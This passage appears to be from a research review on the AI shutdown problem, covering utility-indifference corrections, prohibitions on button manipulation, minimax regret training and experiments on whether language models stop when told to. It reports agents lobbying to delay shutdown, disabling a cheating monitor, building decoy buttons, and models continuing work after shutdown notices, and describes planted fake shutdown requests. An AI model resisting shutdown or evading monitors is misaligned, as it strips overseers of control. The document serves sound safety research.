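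Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. The agent would consider what would happen without a press, instead of what it could infer from the absence of a press. Armstrong's version comes close to this. A press sends a signal down a wire, where a random event, ideally a quantum measurement, almost always lets it through. The correction makes a world where the signal gets through worth as much to the agent as a world with the same history where the signal is blocked. (The chance of blocking can't be zero, or the calculation may divide zero by zero.) If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent now gets what it would have had after tails with a blocked signal, which is nothing, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

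The drawback is that the value of shutdown now depends on what the agent expects in a strange world. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes people there panicking and trying again to change the AI or shut it down. Suppose the agent expects only 4 in such a world, so a press is worth 4 to it, while no press is worth 10. If it thinks a press is 30% likely, it would give up as much as 1.8 to prevent one. Without any correction, it would give up as much as 3, so the correction weakens the incentive to prevent a press but doesn't remove it.

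We could also imagine an outside force that stops the press whatever the arm does. The coin remains fair, so the arm is again useless. But an agent that cares about imaginary interventions may ignore real requests. A critic of the design in *Stop button towards a causal solution* pictures an AI locking the doors to its button. The AI explains that people want to press the button for ordinary reasons, and that it cares only about cases where an outside intervention made them want to.

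Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar trade-off for a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, for an average reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for doing the job honestly. One repair rewards it for serving guests who would have had a wristband if it had always checked their ID. The robot then behaves well, but its reward no longer depends on the real wristband. They note that this repair doesn't help when an event is meant to give people actual control, as pressing a shutdown button is. For those cases, they base the reward on events that the robot can't influence, such as random ID checks by a human.

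### Computing the correction after the press

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, changes when the agent computes the correction. The 2015 formula looks ahead from the action before the press. Holtman's version waits until the press and compares what the agent could achieve from that exact situation under each goal:

f(x) = V(U_N, x) − V(U_S, x),

where x is the state of the world at the press and V is the expected value from there on.

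Holtman tested the new correction on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent prefers to build petrol cars until people press a button, after which it should build electric ones. It can also sacrifice one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. The uncorrected agent lobbied for delay. Because the agent could predict the press with certainty, the expected value without a press in the 2015 formula was undefined. When Holtman replaced the undefined value with zero, the agent still lobbied. With the new correction, it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

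Holtman also tried a version of the coin example in which the agent could bet one step's output, double or nothing, and build an arm to press the button if the agent lost. Under the 2015 formula, the agent took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Under the new one, it refused unless the chance was at least 50%. Building the arm used no resources, so the agent still built it whenever the bet was worth taking. Holtman's remedy is to make tampering take a lot of resources. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages from a control center, and treat a missing message as a button press.

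The new correction doesn't fix the neglect. In one run, the agent stopped production to improve its petrol line just before the press, and never used the improvement. In another, it wouldn't give up a single car to protect its ability to build electric ones. Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which an agent with only the post-press goal would achieve too little. The penalty applies whether or not a press has come, so it creates no incentive to lobby. With the penalty added, the agent protected the equipment.

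The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol line that ignored stop signals. But it wouldn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that made only engines, because the post-press goal counts only finished cars. To prevent this, Holtman relies on the agent's ordinary interest in being able to redirect its helpers, which doesn't guarantee that the agent won't build such a line.

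Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent could delete a correcting term without losing any expected reward. They suggest making the correction slightly incomplete so that the agent keeps a small stake in what follows the change. Holtman tried a correction at 90% strength, without the penalty, and the agent avoided the unstoppable petrol line but began to lobby a little.

With the correction at full strength, Holtman's agent had some reason to keep it, because a successor without it would waste cars on lobbying. But a bribe of 6 petrol cars was enough to make the agent give the correction up. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent easier to threaten and lead it to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely hazards.

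Holtman also found that the agent had an incentive to tamper with the calculation. The correction subtracts what an imaginary agent with only the post-press goal would achieve. The real agent could gain by building a device that would detect and sabotage the imaginary one, even though the device would never actually go off. The real agent would then lobby for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner. Holtman removed this incentive by making the imaginary agent physically identical to the real one.

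### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

A more recent repair, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025), lets the agent reject any shutdown request or change of goal without penalty. The designer then sets the reward for each action to its expected value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent will refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In the running example, leaving the button alone earns 10 and blocking it earns 8, plus the bonus in either case if the agent accepts. The agent therefore leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. The arm in the coin example is useless because an agent that refused to shut down would still get nothing after tails.

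The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses and cares about no later reward, so it has no reason to preserve its goal. But it still plans as if it would survive every press, and it has no reason to avoid an action that happens to prevent requests at no loss to itself. Hudson therefore also recommends ensuring that the agent would lose something by disrupting the shutdown channel.

In one test, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt gave them the ordinary goal and a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they tried to cheat about as often.

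To cover successors, Hudson penalizes actions that create agents without the same property. This requires a list of such actions, which he leaves to later work to define fully. For the near future, he suggests approximating it with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but a capable agent could probably find other ways to get work done on its behalf.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks several separate utilities in strict order, with preserving the ability to shut down above the task. This gives the agent a direct reason to maintain its button. But Soares and colleagues had warned against preserving shutdown behavior above all else, because an agent might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

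## Rules that forbid manipulation whenever another option exists

The correcting term is meant to remove the agent's reason for manipulating its button. A blunter approach leaves that reason in place and forbids the manipulation. People follow prohibitions like this all the time, and economists have studied such prohibitions because they make choices depend on the menu.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket that holds one apple, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple if the basket holds two. Adding an apple that she doesn't take changes her choice, but her behavior isn't confused.

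She nevertheless breaks two standard conditions on choice:

- Contraction (Sen's condition α): an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- Expansion (Sen's condition γ): an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the menu that combines them.

The guest breaks contraction because she takes an apple when there are two but leaves that same apple when it is the only one. She breaks expansion because she takes nothing when either apple is there alone but takes an apple when both are there.

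*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells a similar example. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness you take the small apple over the big one. If you applied the same preferences to all three desserts, any choice would break contraction, because for each dessert there is another you would take over it. No choice would break expansion, because there is no dessert you would take over both of the others.

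In another of Sen's examples, the menu matters because it carries information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks contraction, and it also breaks expansion if she would choose tea over cocaine when those were her only options. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain her choices with a fixed ranking of possible outcomes, so that the offer changes only her beliefs about the house. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine.

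An agent could leave its button alone for the same kind of reason. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, blocking always works and lowers the payoff by 2, and a press is 30% likely. Leave is then worth 7 and Prevent 8. An agent that finds its button unguarded might suspect a test. If it expected to lose 10 for blocking during a test, it would leave the button alone whenever it thought a test was more than 10% likely. This is a poor safeguard, because the agent would block the button once it was confident that it wasn't being tested. It isn't really an escape from the theorems either, since new information changes the lotteries the agent is choosing between. The last apple is a better model for a designer, because the guest's restraint comes from a norm.

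### A prohibition for the button

Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option the chooser may not pick from it. The chooser crosses out the forbidden options and takes the best of the rest according to a single ranking. Bossert and Suzumura require only that every menu keep at least one permitted option.

The matching norm for the button forbids Prevent and Cause on every menu that contains Leave. It never forbids every option on a menu, because it always permits Leave. On a menu without Leave, the agent maximizes its expected payoff.

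With the numbers above, the agent leaves the button alone, although Prevent is worth 1 more. It would do the same even if blocking didn't lower its payoff, or if carrying on were worth a million. When blocking loses nothing, minimax regret can at best produce a tie. The prohibition avoids this limit because it lets the agent pick an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

The agent is otherwise an ordinary maximizer and should be useful. It doesn't have to randomize, and it takes into account the chance that the button will be pressed. Unlike an agent with the correcting term, it would save its work before a possible shutdown if the odds justified it.

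When only Leave, Prevent and Cause are available, the agent's choices fit a fixed ranking with Leave at the top, so they reveal no menu dependence. A fourth option changes this. Suppose the agent can also send its operators a one-sided progress report, which the designer didn't think to forbid. Writing the report lowers the payoff by 0.5 and cuts the chance of a press from 30% to 20%, so this option is worth 7.5.

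| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Leave, Prevent | Leave |
| Leave, report | Report |
| Prevent, report | Prevent |
| Leave, Prevent, report | Report |

These choices form the same cycle as the desserts. The agent breaks contraction because it picks the report from the menu of three but not when the only other option is Prevent. It never breaks expansion. If it chooses an option from two menus and either menu contains Leave, that option can't be forbidden, and it is at least as good as everything permitted on both menus.

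None of this contradicts Thornley's theorems. If we say this agent prefers Prevent but obeys a norm, it violates his assumption that agents avoid actions they disprefer, so the theorems no longer predict its behavior. If we instead infer its preferences from its choices, its preference between Prevent and the report reverses from one menu to another, which violates Option Set Independence.

### Writing the menu into the outcome

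A skeptic can reply that the agent's preferences don't depend on the menu at all, and that we have just described the outcomes too crudely. Blocking the button when the agent could have left it alone is one outcome, and blocking it when the agent had no such choice is another. The agent then has a single ranking for every menu:

1. Blocking when it couldn't have left the button alone
2. Sending the report
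3. Leaving the button alone
4. Blocking when it could have left the button alone

Option Set Independence and Transitivity now hold. But the agent still doesn't block, so another condition must fail. The agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation because, given two trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave or Prevent at the button, it prefers the one with Leave.

Thornley's definitions strongly support this redescription. A trajectory includes every state, and each state determines which actions the agent had, so the trajectory already records that the agent blocked its shutdown button when it could have left it alone. In his framework, the prohibition looks more like an aversion to manipulation than like menu dependence.

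Philosophers disagree about how finely one may describe outcomes. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) illustrates the problem with Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down mountaineering to stay home would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we distinguish staying home out of cowardice from staying home for other reasons. But if we could draw any distinction we liked, we could make any preferences transitive, and requiring transitivity would rule nothing out. Redescribing outcomes in this way would also make minimax regret satisfy Option Set Independence. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

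It's hard to say when that would be rational. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines that Maurice would stay home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real thing. To decide whether that feeling justifies a distinction between outcomes, we already have to know whether Maurice may rationally care about it.

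James Dreier proposed testing whether people's preferences fit together in hypothetical comparisons, without judging what they care about. One such comparison is between mountaineering and staying home if staying home weren't cowardly. The button agent passes, since it would rather block than leave the button alone if blocking weren't forbidden. But Filipović's investor Herb also passes, though he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat simply because of how he feels about each pairing. Mamou objects that people whose preferences seem reasonable can also fail the test. One of his characters prefers mountaineering to staying home and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers staying home to Rome because she would be homesick there.

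Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about, and leaves the question of which descriptions are acceptable to a separate theory. Filipović answers that Herb cares about his pairings, so this assumption permits his choices too. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity don't hold in every domain.

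The shutdown problem doesn't require settling most of this dispute. Redescription can't make the First Theorem vacuous, because Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation specifies which trajectories the agent must be indifferent between. It plays the same role as Broome's restriction, except that Thornley doesn't present the indifference as a requirement of rationality. A designer is free to build an agent without it, but whether anyone could do so reliably is a hard question.

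### Too narrow or too weak

Thornley describes how designers might train the agent in an environment where it can block someone's access to the shutdown button, giving it a lower reward when it does. Eventually the agent always lets the person through, and the designers conclude that it is averse to blocking. But it may have learned only to avoid the methods they trained against. It could still hide behavior that people would dislike, make threats, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. The designers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or just a longer list of actions to avoid. Thornley suspects a list is a real possibility, because no simple formula separates manipulation from other behavior.

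The progress report is a small example of such a gap. A prohibition also makes gaps more valuable to the agent. Suppose an unlisted method could stop every press without any loss, and was therefore worth 10. An agent free to choose Prevent already gets 8, so it would give up at most 2 to find this method, while an agent restricted to Leave gets 7 and would give up as much as 3.

Thornley's other worry is that the aversion might be too weak. Suppose training produces an aversion that counts as a loss of 100. With a 30% chance of a press, and blocking still lowering the payoff by 2, the agent blocks the button only if carrying on is worth more than 340. If nothing in training was worth more than 50, the agent would never have blocked the button there, and its designers couldn't have distinguished this aversion from one ten times as strong. But the agent would block the button the first time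 it found an opportunity worth 1,000.

A strict prohibition holds no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking it. A designer could try to enforce one in code by deleting Prevent and Cause from the list of actions before the agent chooses. But the code would need an explicit definition of manipulation, which is likely to be narrower than the concept a neural network could learn from examples.

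Thorstad is more optimistic about what agents learn. Replying to a different argument about behavior outside training, he points out a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned what theft is. This seems right for theft, and counts against the idea that an agent would learn only a list. But theft is a fairly clear concept, while a one-sided report is a borderline case of manipulation, and an agent that gains by avoiding a press of the shutdown button has a reason to look for borderline cases.

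### Agents that respect requests

Thorstad also doubts that designers would need to train this particular aversion. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it there, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once someone makes a request. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything.

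He therefore adds an initial step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between complying with that request and blocking the button after receiving it, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without special training. He thinks designers would have to train the aversion separately only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. In his view, the difficulty of full alignment doesn't show that the agent would have that disposition.

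This answers the worry about narrowness well, because respect for a request doesn't depend on a list of methods. But the agent has the preference Thorstad describes only once a request has been made. He allows that, without a request, the same agent may be indifferent to whether it manipulated the button. If it also prefers to carry on and meets Thornley's other conditions, the First Theorem applies to it, and it blocks the button before anyone makes a request.

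To close this gap, the agent would have to care about what people would want if they knew what it was doing, and not only about what they have requested. Such an agent might well be safe, but it would also be close to aligned, and we want a shutdown button because we don't have an aligned agent.

### Arriving without the option to leave the button alone

The prohibition applies only when Leave is on the menu, so the agent may have a reason to delete Leave in advance, as a regret minimizer may delete a project. Suppose it can sign up for a maintenance routine that will either lock the button or press it, depending on what the agent enters. It predicts that it will get 7 if it keeps Leave, and 8 if it arrives with only Prevent and Cause. It would give up as much as 1 to enroll. If carrying on were worth 1,000, it would give up as much as 298. (A hungry guest could do something similar by slipping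 an apple of her own into the basket.)

A designer could respond by applying the norm to whole plans. The agent would reject every plan that includes manipulation, as long as some available plan leaves the button alone. When it first considers the maintenance routine, it can still plan to leave the button alone, so the norm rules out enrolling and then locking the button. This works if the agent sticks to its plan. However, the norm doesn't cover a plan in which another system blocks the button, unless the designer defines manipulation to include what the agent's helpers do.

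Uncertainty causes further trouble, because most actions only change the odds that Leave will be available later. If the norm forbids only actions that are certain to remove Leave, the agent may take an action that is 99% likely to remove it. If the norm forbids any avoidable increase in the risk, the agent must always use the method that best preserves Leave, even if that method does the job badly, and the effect on the button will determine almost every decision. A designer could set a limit in between, such as a 1% risk per action, but an agent that took 100 independent risks of just under 1% would have about a 63% chance of losing Leave at some point.

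## What experiments on trained systems show

Most of the agents discussed above follow their decision rules by definition. A neural network's behavior comes from training, so researchers need experiments to find out which rule, if any, describes it. They have trained agents with minimax regret, measured how added options change language models' choices, and tested whether models stop when told to, but only in separate experiments.

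### Minimax regret as a training objective

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses minimax regret to address goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the simplest task, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese anywhere else. Going to the corner is a proxy goal that requires different behavior from the true goal only when the cheese is elsewhere.

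If mazes with the cheese away from the corner are rare, ordinary training does little to teach the mouse to go to the cheese rather than the corner. Suppose they make up 1% of the training mazes and reaching the cheese is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible score, but its regret in each of the rare mazes is 1. Regret-based training therefore adds an adversary, a program that keeps choosing mazes in which the mouse falls far short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it more of the rare mazes.

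Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a worst regret within ε of the smallest achievable, its expected return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of mazes. The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the smallest achievable worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so at most ε on average, however common each maze becomes after training. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a policy that always pursues the proxy can still come within ε of the best training score if the mazes that separate the two goals make up a share of ε or less.

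The experiments used three tasks on small grids. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used up a key to open each chest. It trained mostly with 3 keys and 10 chests, where every key is useful. It then faced 10 keys and 3 chests, where a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would collect too many.

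Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. Both methods require the best possible score in a level, which the researchers either estimated from the agent's best past result or computed exactly.

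With ordinary training, the agent reliably pursued the true goal only when the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact scores did well in all three tasks even at a share of 1 in 100,000.

The method failed when the adversary couldn't find levels that separated the goals or couldn't recognize them. It came across fewer such levels as their share fell, and at zero it could succeed only if its edits could create some. In the key task, ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so its best past result was a poor estimate of the best possible result, and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret.

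### What the training goal would have to include

In these experiments, the training process minimizes regret, but the agent itself doesn't have to compare options by regret. A perfectly trained agent would get the highest available return in each maze, and its choices would fit a fixed ranking by expected return. It would therefore satisfy Option Set Independence, so perfect training of this kind offers no escape from the shutdown theorems.

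Minimax regret training could even make an agent more likely to resist shutdown. Suppose the training reward counts only the agent's work, and some levels contain a shutdown button. An agent that leaves the button alone and shuts down misses the reward for the rest of its work. That missed reward counts as regret, so the adversary would select such levels, and training on them would teach the agent to block shutdown.

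For the result to help with shutdown, the training goal would have to reward the agent more for leaving the button alone than it could gain by blocking it. The adversary could then address Thornley's worry that an agent might learn to avoid only the methods of manipulation it was trained against. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the reward function subtracts 100 for manipulation. An agent that has learned not to cut the button's wire, but still builds a decoy button, gets −90 where it could have had 0. Its regret is 90, so the adversary would tend to choose levels where the agent builds a decoy.

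But if the reward function doesn't count the decoy as manipulation, building it yields 10, and an agent that leaves the button alone has a regret of 10. The same adversary would then train the agent to build decoys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably reflects the true goal in the levels that matter, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

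Regret-based training could produce something closer to a minimax regret agent if the agent couldn't see which level it was in. Suppose it can't, and the levels differ only in whether the humans intend to press the button. Then no policy is optimal in both. If blocking loses 2, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is the randomized one worked out earlier, which blocks four times in five. Even this agent would have learned only how to act with the options it had in training. If someone added a risky project later, the agent might not respond as the minimax regret rule requires.

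### How added options change language models' choices

Language models also show the decoy effect. The decoy is usually clearly worse than one existing option but not the other. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored a job candidate more when the list contained a decoy for that candidate, even if the prompt warned about decoys. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found this effect and three related ones in several GPT models. The models were still sensitive to added options when asked for suggestions or for pros and cons. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch (2025) found that decoys also influence agents that choose products through a graphical interface.

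Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the size of such effects in 12 models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and risk. It then chose again with a third portfolio on the list that had a lower return and a higher risk than either. Buchanan and Foster scored the results with

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

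where D is the change in the log-odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. The score is 1 if the odds don't change, 0.5 if they change by a factor of 3, and about 0.12 if they change by a factor of 15.

Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta. This was the models' weakest result apart from their bias toward particular positions in the list. They always gave higher probability to a portfolio that was better on both measures, and their choices between pairs of portfolios rarely formed cycles.

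The scores partly reflect how strongly a model responds to anything. For the seven models whose internal scores were available, Buchanan and Foster also estimated how far a one-unit rise in a portfolio's value moves the log-odds:

| Model | Response to value | Score with the third portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 0.76 |
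| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.12 |

The smaller Llama model barely reacts to the third portfolio, but it barely reacts to returns and risks either. The five closed models don't show this pattern, though most of these models' probabilities had to be estimated from repeated samples.

Training can change how much a model's choices depend on the menu. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model to match a chosen attitude to risk, its score fell from 0.920 to 0.587 for one target and 0.355 for another. When they also penalized unwanted effects, such as a change in the odds when a third portfolio was added, the scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948. A designer could therefore probably train a model to be more or less menu-dependent, but these experiments don't show how to limit that dependence to choices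 about a shutdown button.

The clearest evidence on what drives the effect comes from a commercial system called Jev, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made almost 300,000 calls to it for *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* In most of them, Jev had to identify what a customer wanted. The researchers started with the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

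Every type of added label changed the odds between the first two labels, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, whereas repeating the same call typically changed them by a factor of less than 1.2. Even adding an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds. With 255 options, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2 to 3. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer raised the odds of the right one by about 10%, which is the opposite of a decoy effect.

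Some of this menu dependence is sensible. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the probability of the right answer fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. If the odds between the original two labels had stayed fixed, the probability would have fallen to about 0.49 just because the wrong answer was listed twice.

Jev's menu dependence almost disappeared when Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. The same system can be menu-dependent or nearly menu-independent depending on how the question is asked, so a menu effect needn't come from a fixed decision rule inside the system.

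### Why these effects are not evidence of regret

Most of these studies measure changes in odds, which needn't violate Thornley's Option Set Independence. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model asked in a survey how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, the model might assign a probability of 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds fall from 12:1 to 5:1, but the ranking stays the same. Buchanan and Foster likewise find that adding an option changes the strength of a model's preferences more than their order.

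Reversals are most likely when a model is close to indifferent. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, swapping the order of two portfolios never changed which one a model chose if one was clearly better. But when the two were about equally good, the models picked the same position in both orders, and so switched portfolios, 42% of the time. Designs such as the correcting term leave an agent indifferent between leaving the button alone and blocking it at no loss, so the order of the options or an irrelevant extra option might determine which it does.

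Minimax regret also predicts the wrong pattern, since it can't produce a decoy effect. An added option can change its choice only if that option is very good in some state, and none of these experiments added such an option in a way that would test the prediction.

The evidence on cycles is similarly ambiguous. If a model had a single ranking and made independent random errors, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picked x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it would pick x over z at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset tested. A model that follows regret theory could produce violations like these, but so could one that switches among several ordinary rankings, which is the explanation the researchers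 favor.

### Whether models stop when told to

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of math problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message told the model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

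Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

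Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the instructions made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that it also vanished when the prompt explained that the way to shut down was to keep using the command. The same happened when the prompt said that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That result is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, since this prompt gave the models more reason to resist.

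Thorstad also points out that the experiment used a single harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models. He is right that the results provide little evidence about catastrophes, but a shutdown mechanism that depends on careful wording is still a weak safeguard.

The experiment by Biyani and colleagues, described at the start, covered many more situations. They used six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded sessions, which gave 63,000 tests in all. Besides checking a request's signature, a model could stop, postpone shutdown or refuse. In a smaller set of runs, they removed the signature check and everything that identified a trusted operator. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The results on command-line tasks were as follows:

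| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

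When models had no way to verify requests to stop, those that ignored fake requests often ignored real ones too, so much of what looks like resistance may be suspicion. But suspicion doesn't explain all of it. In sessions taken from real developers' work, 61% of the failures to stop came after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The timing and wording of the request also mattered. On the main set of coding tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and some models explained that they had almost finished. On the command-line tasks, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the session, mostly because it became less suspicious. A warning that the model had nearly used up its budget sometimes backfired. Kimi, for example, took it as a reason to apply its fix quickly, although the message also told it to stop.

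The models' stated reasons are weak evidence of how they decide. On the coding tasks, the models gave no justification for 52% of their failures to stop. Biyani and colleagues also used Jev to sort the reasons into categories. Given what Rajput and colleagues found, the share in each category could depend on which other categories were listed.

### What it would take to identify the rule

Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions, as did Google DeepMind. Biyani and colleagues varied the task, timing, wording and verification method. A test of menu dependence would instead add or remove an option while keeping the instructions and information the same.

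Removing the signature check comes closest, because it takes an action off the menu. But the model also loses the information the check would provide, and Biyani and colleagues removed the trusted operator at the same time. As with Sen's invitation to tea, the menu may matter here only because of the information it provides.

Several rules could produce the same results. A model that keeps working when it has almost finished might be maximizing expected utility with a high value on completed tasks, minimizing its regret over unfinished work, or following the instruction it considers most important. A model that stops once the prompt gives priority to shutdown might have changed its estimate of what the user wants, or it might be obeying a prohibition.

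An experiment could tell the rules apart by stating the payoffs and varying the odds of a press. Suppose the payoffs are again 10 and 0, and blocking the button always works but loses 4. An expected utility maximizer blocks if a press is more than 40% likely, and an agent that minimizes expected squared regret blocks if it is more than about 31% likely. An agent that minimizes its worst regret ignores the odds and always blocks.

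The experimenters could then add the earlier risky project that yields 20 or −5. The minimax regret agent would now leave the button alone, because its worst regret would be 10, against 14 for blocking. Adding a project that was worse than blocking in both states wouldn't change the agent's choice, so a model whose choice did change would be showing some other menu effect. The experimenters would also have to vary the order of the options. Cullen and colleagues' prompts for models trained to be neutral about their lifespan already state the odds and payoffs this way, so running this test on language models should be fairly easy.
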